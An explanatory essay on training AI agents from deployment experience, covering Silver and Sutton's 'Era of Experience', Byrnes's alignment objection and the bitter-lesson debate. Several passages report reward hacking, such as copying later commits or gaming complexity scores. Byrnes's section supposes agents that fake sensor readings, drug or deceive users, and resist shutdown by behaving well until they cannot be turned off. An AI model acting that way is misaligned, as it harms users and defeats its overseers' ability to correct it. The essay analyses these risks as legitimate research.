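# Learning from deployment experience instead of designed training environments

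## What does it mean to learn from deployment?

Learning from deployment means improving an AI system using records of what it did in real use and what happened next. Developers usually build practice environments, train an AI agent in them, and release it in a form that no longer changes. Some companies now also train on live usage, and some researchers argue that agents will have to learn this way. Most of the terms used in this debate come from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error from a numerical score.

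*Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) adopts the textbook definition of an agent as something that performs actions, observes their effects and uses that feedback to adapt how it acts. Most of the agents discussed here consist of a large language model and a harness. The model is a neural network that produces text and code. The harness is ordinary software that assembles the model's input, runs the tools it calls and passes back the results.

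### A coding agent and a bug

Suppose a programmer asks a coding agent to fix a bug that makes an online shop's checkout page overcharge some customers by a cent. The state is everything relevant to the agent's next action: the request, the files and the output of the commands it has run. An action might be opening a file, running a test, editing a line or asking the programmer a question. The policy is the rule for choosing the next action. Here it is the neural network, whose behaviour depends on its weights (the numbers that training adjusts). The reward is the number that training is meant to increase, for instance 1 if the bug is gone and 0 if not.

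Gazi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World*, write the policy as a probability distribution. At decision *t* the agent draws its action from

$$A_t \sim \pi_t(\cdot \mid \mathcal{H}_{t-1}, S_t),$$

where $S_t$ is the current state and $\mathcal{H}_{t-1}$ the history of earlier states, actions and rewards. Because the action is a random draw, the same policy can fix the checkout bug on one attempt and fail on the next. Training makes use of that variation.

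An episode is one self-contained attempt at a task, after which the environment goes back to its starting point. In the standard setting the best policy for episodes is the one with the largest expected sum of rewards over a fixed number of decisions, the horizon. A stream has no such resets. The programmer merges the fix on Tuesday, a colleague builds a discount feature on top of it on Thursday, and the agent's next request concerns code that its own earlier edit shaped. With no final decision to sum up to, theorists commonly discount the future and maximise the expected value of

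$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} \gamma^{t-1} R_t,$$

with γ a little below 1. The effective horizon is then 1/(1 − γ), so γ = 0.99 gives about 100 decisions. A coding agent can get through that many in a few tasks, and at that setting a consequence that surfaces months later counts for almost nothing.

### Practice before release

A language model's training usually begins with pretraining, in which the network learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of human writing. Reinforcement learning in designed environments comes later. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people at environment start-ups and AI laboratories for the research group Epoch AI, describe three parts of such an environment. The sandbox, often a sealed software container, lets the model act without affecting anything real. The task is stated in a prompt, and the grader automatically scores the result.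 For the checkout bug, the sandbox would supply the operating system and tools. The task would specify the shop's repository at one particular commit (a saved version of the code), together with tests that currently fail, and the grader would run those tests to see whether they pass.

Algorithms such as GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) depend on the reset, because they have the model attempt the same task many times from the same starting point and compare the scores. If three of sixteen attempts fix the bug, the update makes the choices in those three more likely. If all sixteen pass, or all fail, the model learns nothing from the comparison. This is why several of Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted tasks that the model already solves at least 2 or 3 percent of the time. People have to build these tasks, and the interviewees put the usual price at 200 to 2,000 dollars each.

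Their chief worry was reward hacking, which means raising the reward without doing what the reward was meant to measure. If the copy of the shop's repository still contains later commits, the model can pass the tests by looking up the fix that a human eventually wrote, and it learns to search the history. Even when the model doesn't cheat, the tests miss differences in quality, since many different patches will pass them and some are much better engineered than others.

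Developers normally release the model with fixed weights after this training. In *Model IDs and versioning*, Anthropic commits to keeping the weights behind a model name unchanged for as long as the name is in use, and to releasing any update under a new name. The surrounding infrastructure, including the safety classifiers and the sampling logic, can still change, so a difference in behaviour from one week to the next doesn't show that the model is learning. Even with fixed weights, developers may or may not train the next model on usage of this one. In *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models*, Dong, Ye and colleagues (2026) object to the general practice of releasing a model as a "static artifact" and discarding the experience it accumulates in use.

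### What real use supplies

In real use, a coding agent works with a real programmer on a company's own code instead of in a sandbox. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, an account of training at the coding company Cursor, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues observe that the computer is much easier to simulate than the person directing the agent. Developers can have a second model play the user, but *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey of simulated environments for language agents, warns that when the imitation is poor, an agent trained this way overfits to quirks of the simulation.

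In exchange, the agent loses the reset and the answer key that a designed environment provides. Version control can undo a bad edit, but it cannot give back the hour the programmer lost or reverse the charges to customers. So the agent normally makes one attempt, and nobody sees how a different one would have gone. The shop may also have no test for the rounding error, in which case the first reliable evidence that the fix failed is another complaint. Dong and colleagues add that the servers where training happens typically cannot reach the user's environment, and that what comes back from it is usually text, not a score.

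Developers must therefore construct a reward from the log. Explicit feedback is a rating the user gives on purpose, such as a thumbs-up. Implicit feedback is behaviour that developers treat as a rating. For example, Jackson and colleagues track whether the agent's edit persists in the codebase and whether the user sends a dissatisfied follow-up. Researchers use the broader term next-state signal for whatever comes after an action, such as a reply, a tool's output or an error message.

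Rewards also differ in whether they reflect consequences. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, the best-known essay making the case for experiential learning, Silver and Sutton (2025) call a reward grounded when it comes from the effects of an action and not from a judgement made before those effects are known. A programmer's thumbs-up is explicit, but it is ungrounded if the programmer has just skimmed the patch and grounded if it follows a week of correct bills. The count of billing errors in that week is also grounded, and it doesn't depend on anyone's opinion.

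Reward hacking still occurs when models learn from real users. Jackson and colleagues mention models that split code into artificially small functions to improve a complexity score, and note that in live training a model can exploit every stage between the user's behaviour and the final reward. An agent rewarded when its edits persist could do well by making edits too trivial for anyone to revert.

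### Four practices that share a name

"Learning from deployment" can refer to at least four practices, and an argument for one is often no argument for another.

| Practice | Who supplies the reward | How fresh the data are | Do the weights change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on old logs | Developers, from outcomes or ratings already in the log | Fixed; earlier policies, or people, produced them | Yes, before release |
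| Retraining in batches on recent usage | Developers, from recent outcomes or user behaviour | Collected since an earlier release | Yes, at each retraining |
| Online reinforcement learning with frequent releases | Users of the current version, through the developers' scoring code | Hours old | Yes, at each release |
| A single agent that never stops learning | The agent's own surroundings, which may include its user | Immediate | Possibly; it may adapt its weights, its context or both |

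Training on old logs suits settings where live mistakes are expensive. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) gives the example of Meta, which trains its advertising bidding policy offline on logged data because errors in live auctions cost money. The policy can't try actions of its own during training, so it can learn only from what an earlier system did.

Batch retraining lets the company decide what goes into the next log. *Reinforcement Learning for Controller Parameters in the Auto-Bidding System at Pinterest* (2026) describes a system in which Pinterest sets aside part of each advertising campaign's traffic and budget for actions chosen uniformly at random, while the learned policy handles the rest. A network trained offline on the resulting records fills in a table of settings, which the live bidder reads instead of running the network. Dong and colleagues propose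 a similar cycle for language models, in which the user's side collects attempts, the server trains on them, and the improved model returns to the user's side to collect more. They tested it only on two text-based puzzle games, Frozen Lake and Sokoban, with no human users.

Online reinforcement learning shortens the cycle. Cursor can release a new checkpoint (a saved version of the weights) as often as every five hours, according to Jackson and colleagues. The word "online" is slightly misleading, because the model that answers the programmer about the checkout bug stays the same throughout the conversation. The company updates it some hours later, after training on that conversation along with many others and checking the result for regressions.

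Silver and Sutton envisage an agent that never stops learning and carries its own experience forward over months or years. This agent learns from its individual history, whereas the other practices pool experience from many users, campaigns or past systems to improve a shared policy. Gazi and colleagues, who study systems such as health apps that adapt to a patient, treat the practices as parts of one process, in which an algorithm learns during a deployment, and people then analyse the data and redesign the system before the next deployment. The online and offline work can overlap in time, so real systems will not always fit in one row of the table.

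Freshness matters because data can be on-policy, meaning they come from the same version of the policy that training is updating, or off-policy, meaning they come from another version. Suppose the old agent always fixed rounding bugs by rounding the total at the end. Its log contains no evidence of how programmers would have reacted to storing prices in whole cents, so a new policy that stores them that way has nothing in the log to learn from. If the log does contain the relevant actions, developers can partly correct for the mismatch, provided they recorded each action's propensity, the probability with which the deployed policy chose it. Jackson and colleagues give the mismatch as a reason for releasing so often. Their training signal is noisy and needs large batches even with on-policy data, and off-policy data would make it easier to push a behaviour past the point where it helps.

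### Changing the weights or keeping notes

An agent can also retain what it learns from experience without any change to its weights. According to Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code, a coding agent, every session begins with a fresh context window (the text the model has before it when it responds). To carry information over between sessions, the harness loads two kinds of file at the start: instructions that the user writes, and notes that the agent writes for itself from the user's corrections. Once the programmer has explained that the shop should store prices in whole cents, a note recording this can save them from explaining it again in later sessions.

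*Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues, 2026) represents an agent's behaviour as $\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid c)$, which experience can alter through the context *c* or the weights *θ*. Adding notes to the context needs no training and takes effect on the next task, but old and new notes must share limited space, and the model must process them again every time. Updating the weights takes up no context, but it takes substantial resources, and an update that helps with one task can harm performance on others. Notes are also easier to transfer between models. *Learning on the Job* (2026), which studied agents with frozen weights, found that stores of experience remained useful when the researchers moved them from one model to another.

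*Continual Learning Exam* (2026) counts both routes as continual learning, as long as the agent retains what it learned and reuses it. That seems a reasonable definition, but under it a company can truthfully advertise an agent that "learns from you" even if every customer gets the same underlying model.

Mirtaheri and colleagues also compared the two routes. They arranged 109 tasks from four existing benchmarks into streams of 21 to 44 related tasks, one of them made up of issues from a single code repository. A fairly small model, with 9 billion parameters, worked through each stream. The researchers scored it on every task before it could learn from that task, so any gain had to come from earlier ones. Without learning, its average success rate was 28.8 percent. Weight updates by GRPO raised this to 37.0 percent, the best way of keeping past attempts in context to 49.4 percent, and the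 best combination of the two to 51.6 percent. A different weight-update method, in which the model learns to imitate a copy of itself that has seen extra feedback, did slightly worse on average than no learning.

The large advantage for context is probably partly due to the shortness of the streams. In the longest one, a series of faulty database queries to repair, GRPO alone did about as well as context alone. The agents' behaviour on those tasks also suggests a reason to combine the two. With past attempts in context, the model increasingly submitted its answer without first running a query against the database. When the researchers added GRPO, this checking declined at first but recovered as the stream went on. However, the setup provided resets and an answer key, which real use lacks. The model made sixteen parallel attempts per round, each in a fresh session, and the benchmark's own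 grader scored every one.

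## Why do Silver and Sutton say agents must learn from experience?

The agents that Mirtaheri and colleagues tested depended on resets and an answer key. Silver and Sutton expect the strongest future agents to learn mostly without either. David Silver was a central figure in AlphaGo and AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing programs, and Richard Sutton helped pioneer reinforcement learning and won the Turing Award. Their essay, an eight-page preprint of a book chapter, came out in April 2025 and contains no new experiments.

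Silver and Sutton divide the recent history of AI into eras. In the era of simulation, agents used reinforcement learning to master chess, Go, StarCraft II and other problems that came with a simulator and a clear reward. In the era of human data, developers found that a network trained on an enormous amount of human writing could do far more kinds of things, and the field largely set aside learning by trial and error. Silver and Sutton think agents gained breadth in this shift but lost the ability to discover knowledge for themselves, which AlphaZero had used to find new strategies for chess and Go. They expect agents in the coming era of experience to have both. The Decoder, a news site, connects the essay with Sutton's earlier "bitter lesson", the claim that general methods backed by computing power eventually beat methods built on human insight.

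### Three premises about human data

Silver and Sutton first argue that in mathematics, coding and science, most of the data sources that could still improve a strong agent have already been used in training or soon will be. They also write that progress from supervised learning on human data alone is slowing, but they cite no measurements. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in the newsletter *AI #196*, reports that OpenAI has since published how the perplexity of its pretraining improved over time. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text, so lower is better. The improvement suggests that pretraining hasn't stalled, but it is weak evidence about how much good text is left, because larger networks and better methods can also lower perplexity.

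The second premise would hold even if the supply of human data were unlimited. New theorems, technologies and scientific breakthroughs aren't in the existing record, so an agent can't acquire them by copying it. Silver and Sutton say only that imitation "in isolation" is unlikely to produce superhuman ability in many important areas. A model trained on the work of millions of people may still outperform any one of them by combining what they know. The limit Silver and Sutton have in mind is the whole of recorded knowledge, which is much more than any one person knows.

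This premise is hard to test because developers no longer train leading models by imitation alone. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic's model Claude and Levent Alpoge have proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous open problem, with a proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. If so, a system that started from human text has gone well beyond it. But language models also go through reinforcement learning, so we can't tell from this result how far imitation alone would have got.

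Silver and Sutton support their claim that agents must learn from experience with examples from the history of science. An agent trained on human reasoning from 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem in terms of spirits, while one trained on the reasoning of 300 years ago would have used Newton's mechanics. People moved beyond each way of thinking by running experiments and revising their principles. An agent that couldn't interact with the world would have kept the way of thinking in its training data. This seems right about science as a whole, but most scientists learn most of what they know from other people's published results. The example therefore shows that someone has to run the experiments, but not that every agent needs its own lifelong stream of experience.

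The third premise is that ungrounded rewards, such as an expert's judgment of an action before anyone sees its results, usually put an "impenetrable ceiling" on performance. Suppose an agent finds an unfamiliar cake recipe that happens to be excellent. If an expert reads the recipe and marks it down, training makes the agent less likely to propose it again. If the reward instead comes from people who have eaten the cake, the recipe can score well, even if they know less about baking than the expert.

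Silver and Sutton conclude from these premises that training data must keep improving as the agent does. They argue that a strong agent will soon outgrow any fixed procedure for generating data, but that its own interactions with an environment will keep providing better data, because a better agent gets into situations that a worse one never reached.

### What would change about the agents

Silver and Sutton make four proposals. Agents should live in streams of experience instead of short conversations, so that they can pursue goals months or years away and accept a loss now for a larger gain later. They should act and observe through more than text exchanged with a user, for example by running code, operating a computer through its ordinary interface, reading environmental sensors or controlling a robotic arm in a laboratory. Their rewards should be grounded in what happens in the environment.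 They should plan by predicting how their actions will affect the world, not only by imitating human reasoning.

Discounting complicates the first proposal. With γ = 0.99, an agent has a horizon of 100 decisions, which is more than three months if it decides once a day but under two hours if it decides every minute. Silver and Sutton want researchers to return to older ideas that could help. One is the value function, an estimate of the reward still to come, which lets an agent learn from a stream that hasn't finished. Another is temporal abstraction, in which the agent treats a long run of actions as a single step, so 100 steps cover far more time.

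Silver and Sutton suggest that agents plan using a world model, which learns to predict what will follow from each possible action. A health assistant deciding whether to recommend a local gym or a podcast would predict how each would affect the user's heart rate and sleep, and what the user would say. It would then compare its predictions with what happened and correct the model. They add that human language is unlikely to be the most efficient medium for this kind of thought and that agents may find better ones, which would presumably make their reasoning harder for people to read.

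### How the health assistant would get its reward

If a user asks an agent to "improve my fitness", the agent needs a numerical reward to learn from, but no sensor measures fitness directly. Silver and Sutton suggest a neural network that takes in the agent's interactions with the user and the environment and outputs a single reward. The network might combine resting heart rate, sleep and steps for the fitness request, or use exam results for "help me learn Spanish".

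The user also reports from time to time how satisfied they are, and these reports adjust the reward network. Silver and Sutton describe the resulting two-level scheme in words. In symbols, let $x_t$ be the measured signals, $g$ the user's goal, $r_\phi$ the reward function with adjustable parameters $\phi$, and $U$ the user's satisfaction. The lower level finds the policy that earns the most measured reward, and the upper level finds the parameters whose policy satisfies the user most:

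$$\pi_\phi = \arg\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_\pi\!\left[\sum_t \gamma^{t-1} r_\phi(x_t, g)\right], \qquad \phi^* = \arg\max_\phi \; \mathbb{E}_{\pi_\phi}[U].$$

Suppose the assistant is choosing between two plans. Its reward is the change in daily steps (in thousands), plus a weight times the change in hours slept, minus the change in resting heart rate.

| Plan | Steps | Sleep | Heart rate | Reward if sleep has weight 1 | Reward if sleep has weight 3 |
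|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs before dawn | +4 | −1 | −2 | 5 | 3 |
| Walks at lunchtime | +2 | +0.5 | −1 | 3.5 | 4.5 |

With a weight of 1 on sleep, the assistant recommends the early runs. After a few weeks the user complains of exhaustion, so the upper level raises the weight to 3 and the assistant switches to walks. One complaint has redirected an agent that otherwise learns from thousands of sensor readings, which is what Silver and Sutton mean when they say that a little human data could support a lot of autonomous learning.

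The upper level would be slow, though. If resting heart rate takes a month to settle after each change of plan, one user can try about twelve settings a year, and a realistic reward function would have many more than twelve parameters. Pooling results across users would speed it up but make the assistant less personal.

The measured signals are also proxies, so grounding doesn't guarantee that the effect being measured is the one the user wanted. Beta blockers lower the resting heart rate of people who never exercise, and a student can raise an exam score by memorising past papers. Silver and Sutton include profit and likes in their list of grounded signals, and an agent could increase either without helping its users.

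### A world too large to teach in advance

The argument so far shows at most that agents need feedback from some environment, which a good enough simulator could provide before release. The case for learning during use also needs a reason why no simulator would be good enough, and Sutton has offered one elsewhere. He and Khurram Javed proposed the big world hypothesis, which holds that in many problems the world is vastly larger than the agent. The agent can't observe all of it or store the right action for every situation, so it does better by adapting to the part it currently faces. No developer could have built a training environment that included this user's knee injury, new night shifts and closed gym, as well as every other user's circumstances.

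A larger network could store more of the answers, but Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) argue in *The World Is Bigger!* that an agent is constrained whatever its capacity. They treat the agent as part of the environment it is trying to learn. Roughly, a computer inside the world can't hold a complete copy of a world that includes the computer. Researchers usually study the hypothesis by giving the agent an explicit limit instead, such as a small network. Under such a limit, the agent does best by continually reusing its capacity for whatever matters now, and it never settles on a fixed solution. But these limits can be arbitrary, and they may get in the way of making agents larger.

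The hypothesis implies that a fixed policy will always leave room for improvement, but not how much. Even with fixed weights, the assistant could read about the knee injury in its notes. Only experiments can show whether continual learning improves on that enough to justify its drawbacks, and the answer will depend on the task.

### AlphaProof learned in a designed environment

Silver and Sutton's leading example of the new era is AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that was the first program to reach medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. It started from about a hundred thousand human-written formal proofs. Its reinforcement learning algorithm then generated a hundred million more by interacting with a formal proving system. This is good evidence for the second premise, since the system found solutions that weren't in the human proofs. It is also good evidence for the value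 of a reward that doesn't require a human judge.

AlphaProof is poor evidence for learning from deployment because it learned in a designed environment, with the proving system as the sandbox, the statement to prove as the task, and the proof checker as the grader. It could fail any number of times without harming anyone, start again from the same statement, and get a verdict at once. A health assistant has one user, who ages between attempts. It may have to wait months to find out whether its advice worked, and it has no equivalent of a proof checker for fitness.

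Silver and Sutton partly acknowledge this. They say that simulation-era agents never moved from closed problems with one precise reward to open-ended problems with many vague rewards. They believe that agents can now do so by combining the ability to operate computers with reinforcement learning methods that work on open-ended reasoning. This was a forecast in April 2025, and AlphaProof doesn't test it because AlphaProof worked on a closed problem with a precise reward. They use "experience" to mean both practice in a simulator and use by real people, and their best results come from the simulator.

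### Their own account of the risks

Silver and Sutton expect agents that learn from experience to speed up scientific discovery by designing and running their own experiments, and to be more useful as personal assistants. They also expect job losses, and they accept that this kind of learning will increase some safety risks. People have fewer chances to step in when an agent acts on its own for long periods, and an agent that has moved away from human ways of thinking may be harder to interpret.

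They also see three possible safety benefits. First, an agent that keeps learning can adjust when hardware breaks or a pandemic changes how people live, and it might notice that its behaviour is upsetting someone and stop. Second, developers can gradually correct a bad reward function by using signs of users' distress as feedback. In the thought experiment about an AI told to make paperclips, people would object and the reward would change long before the AI used up the planet's resources. Silver and Sutton say this kind of correction isn't guaranteed to work. Third, learning from the physical world takes time, so the need for real trials, such as drug trials, may slow down any AI that is improving itself.

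Their leading example, AlphaProof, lacks that last benefit. It could produce a hundred million proofs because nothing in its environment had to happen at the speed of the physical world. The brake works only where agents have to wait for consequences, and developers have strong commercial reasons to look for areas where they don't.

### Byrnes's objection

Steven Byrnes, who works full-time on how to align reinforcement learning agents, agrees that powerful future AI will probably learn the way Silver and Sutton describe. In *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (Byrnes, 2025), he argues that their reward scheme would make such an AI dangerous. If the reward counts steps on a wearable tracker, the agent can strap the tracker to a paint shaker. If it counts hours of sleep, the agent can drug the user. A capable enough agent could force the user to exercise and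 prevent anyone from switching it off. If the reward also includes the user's feedback, the agent can pressure or deceive the user into reporting satisfaction.

In the fitness example, a paint shaker that registers 30,000 extra steps adds 30 to the reward, far more than either honest plan earns. The user would presumably notice and complain, and the upper level could then cut the weight on steps. But that would also cut the reward for real walking, because the same weight applies to real and false steps. Byrnes generalizes this with an imagined scheme that sets coefficients on a hundred measured signals, a space of settings he calls a "100-dimensional snake pit". If every setting leads a powerful agent to behave badly, he says, choosing cleverly among them doesn't help.

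Byrnes's argument is about powerful agents. He accepts that developers can train an agent, see what it does wrong, change the reward and try again, and that this will work and make money for quite a while. He thinks it will fail once an agent can foresee the correction and plan around it, for instance by behaving well until its developers can no longer turn it off. He also thinks that today's language models are a misleading guide to how such agents will behave, because the models take most of their dispositions from human writing. An agent whose behaviour came almost entirely from reward would not inherit ordinary decency from that writing. If he is right, the human data that Silver and Sutton regard as a limit has also been helping to keep models safe.

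Silver had already addressed the problem on DeepMind's podcast, in remarks that Byrnes quotes. He said that a system whose overall goal was human well-being would notice people's distress and change its combination of signals before it did too much damage. He added that he didn't claim to have the answers and that making this safe would take an enormous amount of research. Byrnes replies that Silver is hoping the agent will want to do this, and that nobody has written a reward function that would make it want to. Sutton responded to Byrnes on X, and Byrnes replied.

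A commenter on Byrnes's post noted that AlphaZero became superhuman in games whose rules left almost no way to cheat. In messier areas, the commenter argued, an agent that learned to cheat might never become capable enough to be dangerous, in which case developers would have to solve reward hacking to make progress at all. Byrnes answered that a person could delay the reward until the result was beyond doubt. For example, an agent told to earn a billion dollars would get no reward until the money had been in the bank for a while and the owner had checked where it came from. Such rewards would be rare but accurate, and an agent that could learn from them would become very capable while still caring only about the reward. This seems a fair answer if agents can learn from so few rewards, though Byrnes concedes that nobody has yet invented an algorithm that can.

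Shorter-term goals would reduce the danger, because an assistant whose only goal is to improve fitness over the next hour has little reason to plan against its developers. But long-term planning was a large part of the argument for streams. Byrnes points out that other DeepMind researchers, who work on a technique called MONA, aim to prevent long-term strategies that people can't understand.

Byrnes adds in *Foom & Doom 2* (2025) that programmers write reward functions in code, not natural language, so they can't simply tell the agent what they mean. Silver and Sutton's reward network might avoid this problem if it included a language model, which wouldn't count a paint shaker as exercise. But the reward would then depend on a judgement learned from human data, and a strong agent would have an incentive to find cases the model misjudges.

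### Who is building on the thesis

Sutton has continued to promote the programme, including in a 2025 talk that Amii, the Alberta research institute that hosted it, published as *The Era of Experience & The Age of Design*. Silver has started a London-based company, Ineffable Intelligence. Kahn (2026) reports in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"* that Silver officially left DeepMind before becoming a director of the company in January 2026. In April the company raised 1.1 billion dollars at a valuation of 5 billion, Europe's largest ever seed investment. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AlphaGo's David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud* that in June it chose Google Cloud to provide its computing, on Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips.

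Jerry Tworek, who helped develop OpenAI's reasoning models, has founded Core Automation on a similar view. The Decoder reports in *Google Deepmind pioneer David Silver departs to found AI startup* (2026) that Tworek considers continuous learning one of the last missing pieces, since people have no separate mode for learning. It also reports that some researchers at DeepMind, and many at Anthropic and OpenAI, still think language models can achieve a lot.

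Ineffable's stated aim is an "endlessly learning superintelligence", but it may not begin by learning from users. Of the six new cofounders Kahn names in September 2026, three worked with Silver on AlphaStar, the program that beat top human players at StarCraft II. One of the three, Junhyuk Oh, will run reinforcement learning. StarCraft II is a simulator with resets and a clear winner. A large supply of chips is also most useful when an agent can gather experience at computer speed, and monitoring one person's heart rate for months would hardly use them.

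## Do large language models violate the bitter lesson?

Silver's decision to buy a great deal of computing power and let agents gather their own experience fits an argument that Sutton published six years before their joint essay. In the blog post *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) claims that "general methods that leverage computation" work best in the end, by a wide margin, because computation keeps getting exponentially cheaper. The available computing power hardly changes during a single research project, so building in human knowledge is one of the few ways to improve a system. Over a slightly longer period, much more computing power becomes available, and methods that can use it overtake those that can't. Sutton names search and learning as the two kinds of method that seem to scale with computing power without limit.

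He bases the claim on four observations about the history of AI. Researchers have often tried to build knowledge into their agents. This always helps in the short term, and they find it satisfying. In the long run progress levels off, and the built-in knowledge can even hinder further progress. The breakthrough eventually comes from an opposing approach that scales up search and learning.

Speech recognition is one of his cases. In a 1970s competition sponsored by DARPA, the US military's research agency, some entrants drew on knowledge of words, phonemes and the vocal tract, while others used hidden Markov models, a statistical method that did much more computation. The statistical methods won, and over the following decades statistics came to dominate language processing as a whole. Deep learning later brought another large improvement, relying even less on built-in knowledge and learning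 from huge training sets.

Those training sets were recordings of people talking, so the speech recognition example is awkward to use against language models. Methods that learned from this human-produced data beat methods that built in researchers' theories of how speech works. By that standard, a language model is a good example of the lesson, since it is a general-purpose network trained on as much text as its developers can get. But Sutton ends the essay by asking for agents that can discover things as people do, instead of agents that contain what people have discovered, and pretraining puts a great deal of what people have discovered into the network.

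### What Sutton said in 2025

In the September 2025 interview *Richard Sutton*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and Sutton discussed whether large language models are a case of the bitter lesson. Sutton called this an interesting question but didn't settle it. He said that language models clearly use massive computation and will scale with it up to the limits of the internet, but that they are also a way of putting in lots of human knowledge. He expects systems that learn from experience to overtake them. If that happens, language models will be another example of a method that relied on human knowledge and was surpassed.

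He was less tentative in his criticisms of language models. He argued that their knowledge comes from people and will run out, that they have no goal and so nothing makes one answer right and another wrong, and that they don't learn while people are using them. Only the first criticism follows directly from the 2019 essay. A system could have no goal of its own, or stop learning on release, and still be the best available way to turn computation into ability.

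Later in the interview, Patel asked whether the lesson would still apply after human-level AI arrived, when millions of artificial researchers could hand-craft solutions. Sutton replied that the lesson was an empirical observation about 70 years of history and didn't have to apply to the next 70. So even if language models do go against the lesson, that is a reason to expect them to fall behind but doesn't prove that they will.

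### Knowledge that comes from people

Patel pointed out that most supporters of language models already expect future computing power to go into learning from experience, with a language model as the starting point. Sutton agreed that starting with human knowledge and adding scalable methods later is not bad in principle, but said it has always turned out badly in practice. He speculated that this happens because researchers get locked into the human-knowledge approach. The 2019 essay gives two more reasons: working on one approach takes time from the other, and built-in knowledge tends to complicate methods in ways that make them harder to scale.

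Patel answers at more length in a follow-up essay, *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview*. He borrows a comparison between pretraining data and fossil fuels from Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI. Fossil fuels are finite, but no civilisation could have gone straight from water wheels to solar panels. He also cites AlphaGo, which learned first from human games of Go, and AlphaZero, which learned from scratch. AlphaZero was better, but AlphaGo was already superhuman. Patel accepts that a method needing no human data will probably win in the end, but he denies that this rules out language models as the route to it.

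His main evidence is that developers have used reinforcement learning to get language models to gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad and to write entire working applications. He thinks nobody could have done this starting from an untrained network. A little information theory supports him. If *p* is the chance that an attempt succeeds, a pass-or-fail grade carries on average

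$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits of information. That is one bit when the model passes half the time, about 0.14 when it passes 2 percent of the time, and nothing when it never passes. A network with random weights will not type a working application by accident, so its grades teach it nothing. Pretraining raises *p* enough for trial and error to begin.

Andrej Karpathy, who worked at OpenAI in its early years, tried to train an agent to operate web pages without starting from a language model. He described this project, Universe, to Patel in the October 2025 interview *Andrej Karpathy*. The agent used a keyboard and mouse but almost never earned a reward, so it had nothing to learn from. Developers now train computer-using agents successfully, but they start with a language model.

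*Animals vs Ghosts* (Karpathy, 2025), a response to the Sutton interview, grants much of Sutton's criticism. People write the pretraining text, curate the examples for later training and adjust the mixture of reinforcement learning environments. No one has a single, clean algorithm that could learn from experience in the world alone, and Karpathy isn't sure that one exists. Sutton's favourite examples, AlphaZero and animals, don't persuade him. Go is a simple, closed environment, and evolution has already done most of an animal's training. A newborn zebra can run after its mother within a few dozen minutes, which it could never learn to do through random muscle movements. Developers can't rerun evolution, so they train models to imitate internet documents instead, which Karpathy calls "our crappy evolution". He compares the resulting models to ghosts rather than animals because they are imperfect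 replicas distilled from what people have written.

Patel pointed out a weakness in this comparison, which is that human DNA holds about three gigabytes, far too little to specify every connection in a brain. Evolution therefore seems to supply an algorithm for acquiring knowledge, whereas pretraining supplies the knowledge itself. Karpathy replied that pretraining does both, because the network learns facts and also develops internal circuits for recognising patterns and solving problems. He suspects the facts hold it back, because agents rely on them too much and cope badly with anything unlike what is on the internet. He would like researchers to find a way to remove much of the knowledge and keep the problem-solving part, which he calls the "cognitive core". That is quite close to Sutton's complaint, although Karpathy would still use human text to build this core.

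Sutton and Patel also disagreed about how people learn. Sutton sees infants learning by waving their hands and finding out what happens, and says that supervised learning (training on examples of the correct action) doesn't occur in nature. Patel cited the anthropologist Joseph Henrich's account of Arctic seal hunting. No one could work out every step of finding, killing and safely preparing a seal, so each generation has to copy its elders. Sutton accepted the account but called such learning a small thing on top of trial and error. In *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Richard Sutton*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, one contributor suggests they were talking past each other because Patel's model of intelligence was science and engineering while Sutton's was the human infant. The seal hunt at least shows that an agent can begin with inherited knowledge and go on to learn from experience,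 which is enough for Patel's argument.

Sutton would be right about human knowledge only if progress levelled off. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper in which the ARC Prize Foundation introduced a benchmark of unfamiliar games, gives a reason why it might. According to the paper, reasoning models can automate a field only if their pretraining covered it well and answers in the field can be checked exactly. Human reasoning does not depend on prior knowledge of the field in this way. If the paper is right, companies have to make progress one field at a time by assembling knowledge and building checkers, which looks a lot like the habit Sutton warned against.

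The results from September 2026 are mixed. OpenAI's launch announcement for its newest model, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports a score of 97.6 percent on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems, up from 83.0 percent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. But TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that both models scored 61 on a broad index compiled by Artificial Analysis. The flat score on one index isn't a general plateau, and it may not last. Continued progress wouldn't refute Sutton either, because these models also learn by reinforcement. The claim that human knowledge will hold language models back is still a forecast, and Patel's case for starting with human knowledge is stronger than Sutton's case against it.

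### Goals and right answers

Sutton thinks that having a goal is the essence of intelligence, and he doesn't count predicting the next piece of text as a goal, because the prediction doesn't influence what comes next. For this reason, he rejects the idea that pretraining is a useful starting point. He argues that a prior belief must be about something that can turn out true or false, so a model can't have prior knowledge of the right thing to say if nothing determines what that is.

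Patel replies that imitation is just reinforcement learning with a very short horizon. Each episode lasts for one token (a word or piece of a word), and the reward depends on how well the model predicted it. The two kinds of training can indeed look similar on paper. Pretraining looks for the weights θ that maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\Big[\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t})\Big],$$

where *D* is the collection of human text and $x_{<t}$ the text before position *t*. Reinforcement learning maximises

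$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim \pi_\theta}[R(x)],$$

where *R* is the reward for a whole attempt *x*. The difference that Sutton cares about is in the subscripts. In pretraining, the text comes from *D* whatever the model predicts. In reinforcement learning, it comes from the model's own policy, so a change in behaviour changes what the model learns from next. He is right that pretraining lacks this, and calling it a short episode doesn't supply it.

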